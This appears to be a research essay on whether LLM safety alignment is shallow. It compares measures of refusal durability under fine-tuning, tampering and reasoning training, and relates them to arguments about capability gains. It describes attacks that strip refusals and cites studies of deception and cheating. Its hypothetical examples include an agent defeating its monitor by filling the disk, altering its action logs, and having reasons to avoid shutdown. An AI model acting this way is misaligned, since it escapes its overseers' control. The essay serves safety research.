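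The largest relevant comparison is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn dual-use biology, saved eight versions from each run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's internal activity or weights. They scored each attack by how much it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge.

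Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of the variation in a table of numbers. Three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which they take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. But one component wasn't enough, and the strongest one separated two kinds of harmful fine-tuning from all the other attacks. This suggests that removability is partly distinct from resistance to prompts.

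All 11 attacks used the same biology test, so the scores share a method, which Campbell and Fiske distinguish from the trait being measured. The scores also share a ceiling, because a model that had barely unlearned anything could regain only a little accuracy under any attack. This alone would make the attacks look related. Che and colleagues reduced this ceiling problem by giving more weight to models that had unlearned well, but successive versions from the same training run were still not independent.

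Fine-tuning gave a cautious upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning was less useful for predicting which models prompts would break, because its results varied too little. Among the best versions from each method, it raised accuracy to between 57% and 71% in seven of eight cases. The results of pruning, changes to internal activity and fine-tuning on harmless text correlated better with the success of prompts. Adding tampering results to a four-variable prediction of the worst prompt attack raised its correlation with the outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

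TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, was the exception among the eight. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than ten points. But the model's score on a general conversation test had dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, so it had also lost most of its usefulness. For the methods that kept the model useful, 16 gradient steps recovered more than 30 points.

These experiments concern suppressed capabilities, and a model that has lost knowledge differs from one that declines to use it. Che and colleagues also ran a parallel study on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse and one to comply. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but that is less impressive than it sounds because nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways. They found no clear correlation between tampering and the main prompt attacks, although tampering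 correlated with a private multi-turn attack. Neither study measured token depth or weight-change size.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, varied the training method instead. They started from the base versions of three models and trained each in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason about safety first, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. The table gives the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that each model answered harmfully, followed by the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it refused:

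| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO and the two supervised versions used different training data, so ORPO's low rate of harmful answers could come from its data as much as from its method. Both supervised versions used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety collection.

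Nguyen and colleagues also traced which parts of each network produced refusals. Their use of "shallow" suggests another possible underlying property, which is whether refusal depends on too few components. This property doesn't line up neatly with safety either. In Gemma, refusal was spread evenly across components after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, yet the supervised model answered 31.0% of the harmful requests and the ORPO model answered none. The paper attributes the supervised model's weakness partly to concentration in attention heads, which is hard to reconcile with that even spread. Their results depended on both the training method and the model family, whereas *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes how concentrated a model's refusal is to the training recipe and not to the architecture.

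They conclude that no method achieved all three goals: distributed refusal, safety that can be adjusted without harming other abilities, and safety that small, targeted edits can correct. The last goal may conflict with durability, because an edit that can correct refusals can probably also disable them. If so, developers would sometimes want alignment to be shallow in the sense that small edits can change it.

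The nine models released by Nguyen and colleagues would be a good starting point for measuring token depth, weight-change size and removability together, because their base models are known and their training is documented. Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but a large disagreement between the measures should show up.

### Why a correlation would not be enough

Even a strong correlation across models could appear without a common property inside them. Suppose that two developers each release two models:

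| Developer | Token depth | Harmful examples needed for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Low safety budget | 5 | 30 |
| Low safety budget | 10 | 20 |
| High safety budget | 50 | 300 |
| High safety budget | 100 | 200 |

Across all four models, token depth and resistance to removal have a correlation of about 0.7. Yet for each developer, the model with greater token depth is easier to undo. The developer with more money may have paid for both recovery training and a separate defense against fine-tuning, in which case its budget raised both scores. Increasing the token depth of one of these models would therefore give no reason to expect more durable refusals.

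A weak correlation wouldn't rule out a common cause either, since similar safety training across the sample or noise between fine-tuning runs could hide it. Deliberately changing one measure and seeing whether the others change is therefore more informative than comparing more existing models. So far, such experiments suggest that token depth and removability are connected but separable, and few have measured how weight-change size affects either.

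Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. Che and colleagues' 74 models all derive from one eight-billion-parameter model, and Nguyen and colleagues used only models with eight or nine billion parameters. Outsiders can run prefill tests on some commercial models and sometimes fine-tune them through a paid service, but they can't compare private weights. The companies that train the largest models have the base weights, the aligned weights and the means to fine-tune them, so they could take all three measurements on the same model.

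## Which measure bears on robustness to capability gains

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that some AI system would eventually generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. At the same moment, he wrote, "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow, and to fail to generalize". He meant that good behavior learned in one range of situations wouldn't carry over to the much wider range that a more capable system could reach. He wasn't referring to tokens, weights or fine-tuning.

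### Why alignment might lag behind

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, but it did so through appetites for food and sex, which worked well enough in the conditions of the time. When humans later became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to spread their genes.

He expects something similar in AI because very different kinds of training teach the same ways of thinking accurately, while nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers prefer. He adds that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, so greater ability would work against earlier training to accept it.

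*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives a more concrete version of the asymmetry. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. If the model uses a wrong logarithm to model a suspension bridge, its results will be inconsistent, and it can find and correct the error. Now suppose that training intended to make the model kind has also taught it to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency, but no failed calculation will show that it is a mistake, and the model will decide what to do about it using the values it already has.

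Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argued for the opposite asymmetry, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. In RLHF, the reward model is often a small addition to a much larger language model. Language models also learn a lot about human values in pretraining, because people write so much about their values. A cautious system can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, illustrates the idea with someone who opposes making a super-plague but doesn't know how to make one.

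This is a good argument that capable systems will understand what people want, but a weaker one that they will act on it, which Soares doubts. He said in advance that he wouldn't count a model's skill at moral questions as much evidence either way. Millidge allows that a system trained directly against a reward model may find the reward model's errors, and he doesn't claim to understand fully how training instills values.

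Quintin Pope objected to the evolutionary analogy in 2023. As the review summarizes his argument, humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas so efficiently. Language models already learn from human culture, so they have no similar jump left to make. The review agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but argues that Pope overlooked humans' ability to judge which ideas make sense and build on them, often without any outside check. A system that could do this would keep discovering options that its training never covered. Whether its alignment kept up would depend partly on whether people reviewed each discovery and gave the system feedback before it went further.

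### Three kinds of capability gain

A model's capabilities can grow in three ways. Developers can train the model further, for example on mathematics and programming. The model can work for longer, in less familiar situations and with more tools, while its weights stay the same. Developers can also pretrain a more capable successor and align it from scratch.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests, but this doesn't by itself show that such refusals would fail after a large gain in capability. If the gain comes from working longer on a task, the model's weights don't change, and if it comes from a successor model, the weights are new, so the result is little evidence in either case. If the gain comes from further training, the result supports that conclusion only if the training pushes against refusals and no safety training accompanies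 it.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these premises. Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusing start at 5, which is a 99.3% chance. Each harmful example lowers them by 1, each mathematics problem lowers them by 0.01, and each example of a refusal raises them by 1. Ten harmful examples would then cut the chance of refusal to 0.7%, and so would a thousand mathematics problems. But adding one refusal for every hundred problems would keep the chance at 99.3% indefinitely. The ten-example experiment measured only the effect of harmful examples, so the effects of mathematics problems and refusals need to be measured separately.

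### Reasoning training and refusals

Training intended to improve reasoning does weaken refusals in some models. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied what Yan and colleagues had named reasoning-induced misalignment, in which training on harmless reasoning makes a model answer more harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning, with LoRA, on worked solutions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. They then tested the models on 300 harmful requests and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

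| Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Science score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% → 20.3% | 29.7% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.3% → 25.3% | 33.3% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, first run | 7.0% → 6.3% | 38.4% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second run | 7.0% → 4.7% | 38.4% → 44.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% → 5.0% | 28.8% → 28.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0% → 30.7% | 41.5% → 19.0% |

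Harmful answers roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models, but neither model became clearly more capable. Their science scores moved by less than three points, and the changes in their competition mathematics scores were mostly within the noise. Only the 14B model made large gains on the science questions, and it became slightly safer, although its mathematics results were mixed. Training aimed at capability can therefore weaken refusals, but here the models that lost refusals weren't the ones that gained the most ability.

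To explain the losses, the researchers looked at the models' hidden states. At each layer, they averaged the difference between refusing and complying over 520 harmful requests, scaled the result to length 1 and called it the safety direction, S. They measured how far training had moved the model along it as

d = (h_after − h_before) · S,

where h is the hidden state at the end of a harmful request. A negative d means movement away from refusal. The researchers report that requests with more movement away from refusal also showed a greater rise in harmfulness. The rank correlation was 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model, so movement accounted for about 23% and 8% of the variation in ranks.

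These correlations need some caution. The paper defines movement away from refusal as negative, so its correlation with rising harmfulness should be negative too. The researchers presumably reversed a sign. In the 3B model, harmful answers doubled even though the average displacement was almost zero (−0.013), because movements in different layers canceled out.

Another of their measurements bears on Millidge's argument. After training, a classifier using the models' hidden states could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, built to predict whether a model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The hidden states still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but that information no longer reliably led to a refusal.

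### Damage from a hundred ordinary examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports much greater damage from much less data. After five passes of fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The researchers attribute such failures to routing, the process by which the network's late layers turn recognition of harm into a refusal. In a version with extra safety training, the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. By their measure, refusals also became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

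They then copied the safer model's last-layer hidden state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. Almost no computation happens after the last layer, so copying its state copies nearly the whole result, wherever in the network the difference arose. The 96.9% figure is therefore not strong evidence that the last layer was responsible. The signals in earlier layers are more informative.

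The study does weaken the hope that developers could preserve refusals by filtering out the training examples that oppose them. The researchers trained the same Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. It still gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time with one selection method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Training can apparently remove refusals even when the data don't specifically oppose them.

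However, the training that removed most of the Llama model's refusals also made it considerably less capable. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to chance, after 5,000. Training on 100 examples with LoRA barely changed the score, at 68.2%, and lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.4%.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

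For reinforcement learning, the evidence is more encouraging but less direct. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, followed three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One version had trained on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

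As reinforcement learning continued, scores rose on every chat-based alignment test except one about blackmail. The tests included deception, sabotage of oversight and compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior. On multiple-choice questions close to the invented documents, scores stayed level or fell slightly in two versions of the model. In the version trained on bad behavior, they rose and then fell.

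Capability training evidently doesn't have to make behavior worse. But these models had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained refusals would have survived. OpenAI also found that the bad effects of the documents about misbehavior tended to disappear during later training. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve behavior on some tests while weakening what an earlier stage taught. To know whether alignment survived, a developer has to check the specific behavior that alignment training produced, because a rising average score could hide its loss.

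### What separates the cases

These experiments differ in method, data and scale, so comparing them can't show which of the three matters most. The best single comparison is of method, between LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, but the learning rate and batch size also differed. LoRA's protection faded with more data, as harmful answers rose to 44.8% after 5,000 examples. LoRA also didn't prevent the losses in the two smaller Qwen models.

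Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it trains a model on its own responses. Fraser and colleagues' control experiment, in which a model trained on its own answers, also suggests this.

The kind of reasoning data seems to matter too. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen model on mathematical solutions without marked passages of thinking, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 10.0% to 12.7%. With the main dataset, harm was concentrated in responses that used extended thinking. But the two datasets differed in other ways, and the model's reasoning scores fell after the mathematics training.

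Scale alone doesn't explain the results. The 14B Qwen model kept its refusals while smaller Qwen models lost some of theirs, but Gemma and Ministral also kept theirs, and they are about as small as the 3B Qwen model. A cleaner experiment would start with one aligned model and one set of mathematics problems. Researchers would train one copy on another model's solutions, one on the model's own correct solutions and one by reinforcement learning. They would stop training each copy when it reached the same mathematics score, then compare refusals.

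### Safety training alongside capability training

The assumption that no safety training accompanies capability training fits an attacker or a careless customer better than it fits a developer. Restoring refusals also takes few safety examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, versions of Llama and Qwen that had received extra safety training were fine-tuned on ordinary examples. After 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero, and after 5,000, it took 50 safety examples.

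Developers can also restrain capability training directly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues did this by minimizing

ordinary loss + 0.5 × (average of d² over selected layers),

which discourages any movement along the safety direction. Harmful answers returned to 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B model, at or below their original rates, while science scores ended two to four points below where they had started. In the 3B model, penalizing seven layers did not restore safety, because movement persisted in later layers. The penalty worked once it covered 14. In the 7B model, it worked largely by making extended thinking less common, so it may have suppressed part of what the training was meant to teach.

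In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI mixed alignment into reinforcement learning from the start. They replaced 5% of the standard data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on standard data alone, using the same amount of compute. The mixed model did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests and significantly worse on three, and it averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they saw no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked, so the gains depended on what they rewarded.

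The mixed model also changed less when Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make some aligned behavior harder to undo. If so, capability training could sometimes make alignment more durable.

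The ten-example result is therefore a reasonable warning about developers who train a model hard with a method that disturbs refusals and never check or repair the damage, but it poorly predicts the effects of further training in general. The main weakness of this reassurance is that developers can repair only the behavior they think to test.

### Matching the measures to the gains

Token depth, weight-change size and removability are relevant to different kinds of gain:

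| | Further training | Longer, less familiar work | Successor aligned afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Some relevance | Most relevant, as recovery from a bad start | Only as a test of the training method |
| Weight-change size | Little relevance | None | None |
| Removability | Most relevant, if measured with capability training | None directly | Only as a test of the training method |

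When capability gains come from further training, removability is the natural measure because it shows how a behavior changes when the weights change. But the tests should use training data similar to what developers would use, and they should report how much capability the model gained. For example, they could report the rise in harmful answers by the time a model's mathematics score has improved by ten points. Counting only examples or training steps would treat the Llama model that lost much of its knowledge as if it had become more capable.

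The best objection is that short experiments may not predict long training. A LoRA test that stopped at 100 examples would have missed most of the later damage to Llama, and developers' reinforcement learning runs can last thousands of steps. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring refusals throughout a long run, but they would still be extrapolating to the next one. Token depth is also somewhat relevant, since recovery training made Llama-2's refusals more durable under ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a less direct guide than trying the capability training itself.

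The longer a model works with the same weights, the more it matters whether it can recover from a harmful step. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a 0.1% chance at each step of starting something harmful. If it never turns back, there is a 63% chance that it will be doing something harmful at the end. If it has a 50% chance of turning back at each later step, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A test of the agent's first step would give the same result in both cases. Token depth comes closest to measuring this difference, because it shows whether a model can return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

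But even the agent that usually turns back has a 63% chance of starting something harmful at least once, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. Existing prefill tests also use openly harmful text supplied by someone else, whereas an agent's own mistakes may build up gradually and look reasonable in context. To measure recovery in long tasks, researchers would need to restart agents partway through their own flawed work. The OpenAI studies tested agents for cheating and covert actions. Their whole-task scores are useful evidence of how often agents go wrong, but they don't show how often an agent stops after it has started to go wrong.

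A successor does not inherit the old model's weights or any refusal stored in them. Developers carry over their method and any data or judgments they reuse. Token depth and removability could help if researchers applied one alignment method to models of increasing size and looked for a trend. Ji and colleagues provided evidence of this sort when they found that larger models lost safe behavior faster at first, although the finding comes from very small models.

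Developers might answer that they can test the successor. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose steadily from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking, though openness to correction remained a relative weakness. This is encouraging about alignment methods so far, but it wouldn't persuade Soares, who expects scores on alignment tests to improve until a capability gain makes alignment fail. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without such a failure, though he doesn't specify the thresholds.

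Of the three measures, weight-change size has the weakest case for predicting robustness to any of the three kinds of capability gain, because later training can change behavior without reversing the alignment update, and reasoning training can also leave most weights unchanged. The best counterargument is that LoX made refusals more durable by enlarging part of the alignment update, but the enlargement may only have made refusals more likely. LoRA's early protection doesn't support weight-change size as a measure, because LoRA limits the later update and leaves the original alignment update unchanged.

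### Options that only a more capable system has

None of the three measures tests whether good behavior extends to situations and options that only a more capable system would encounter. For example, developers might train an agent never to switch off the program that monitors it. A more capable version might realize that filling the disk would stop the monitor from recording. It could then fill the disk while still refusing every request to switch off the monitor, even after a harmful opening or extensive fine-tuning.

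Durability can't prevent this kind of failure. The review of the debate cites the human liking for sugar, which suited the foods available 100,000 years ago. The liking has lasted, but people have since invented ice cream and soft drinks. Durable training would also preserve its mistakes, such as the Goodfire essay's example of a tendency to make people dependent.

Some evidence suggests that alignment can extend beyond its training data. In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial behavior only in conversations about health. The model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. But the experiment shows transfer between subjects at roughly the same level of capability, because both models had received the same amount of training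 compute and neither was given a new ability that created new ways to misbehave.

A test of transfer to new abilities needs an action that a model can't take before capability training but can take afterward. Suppose an agent has to complete programming tasks without altering the log of its actions. Developers train it to leave the log alone when simple commands could change it. Other logs use a file format that the model can't yet decode. To confirm that it can't, researchers tell a version without safety training to alter such a log and check that it fails.

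Both versions then receive the same reinforcement learning on decoding files, in tasks that contain no logs. Training continues until the version without safety training can alter the new logs when told to. Finally, the researchers give both versions tasks in which altering a log would help, without telling them to do it, and record how often they do. The results might follow one of these invented patterns:

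| | Alters simple logs | Alters logs in the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Version without safety training | 60% | 60% |
| Aligned version, if the behavior survives and extends | 3% | 4% |
| Aligned version, if the behavior survives but doesn't extend | 3% | 50% |
| Aligned version, if the behavior erodes | 45% | 50% |

Existing durability tests could detect erosion, but a model that altered only the new logs would pass them. Training another aligned copy for just as long on an unrelated skill would show how much erosion comes from further training in general. The tasks would also have to look like ordinary work, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own experiments.

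Researchers could measure token depth, weight-change size and removability in models aligned by different methods, then repeat the experiment on each model to see whether any of the three predicts how well restraint extends to the new logs. Learning to decode one file format is a far smaller capability gain than Soares has in mind, so a good result wouldn't refute him. Experiments with progressively larger gains would show whether the gap between old and new options widens as models become more capable.
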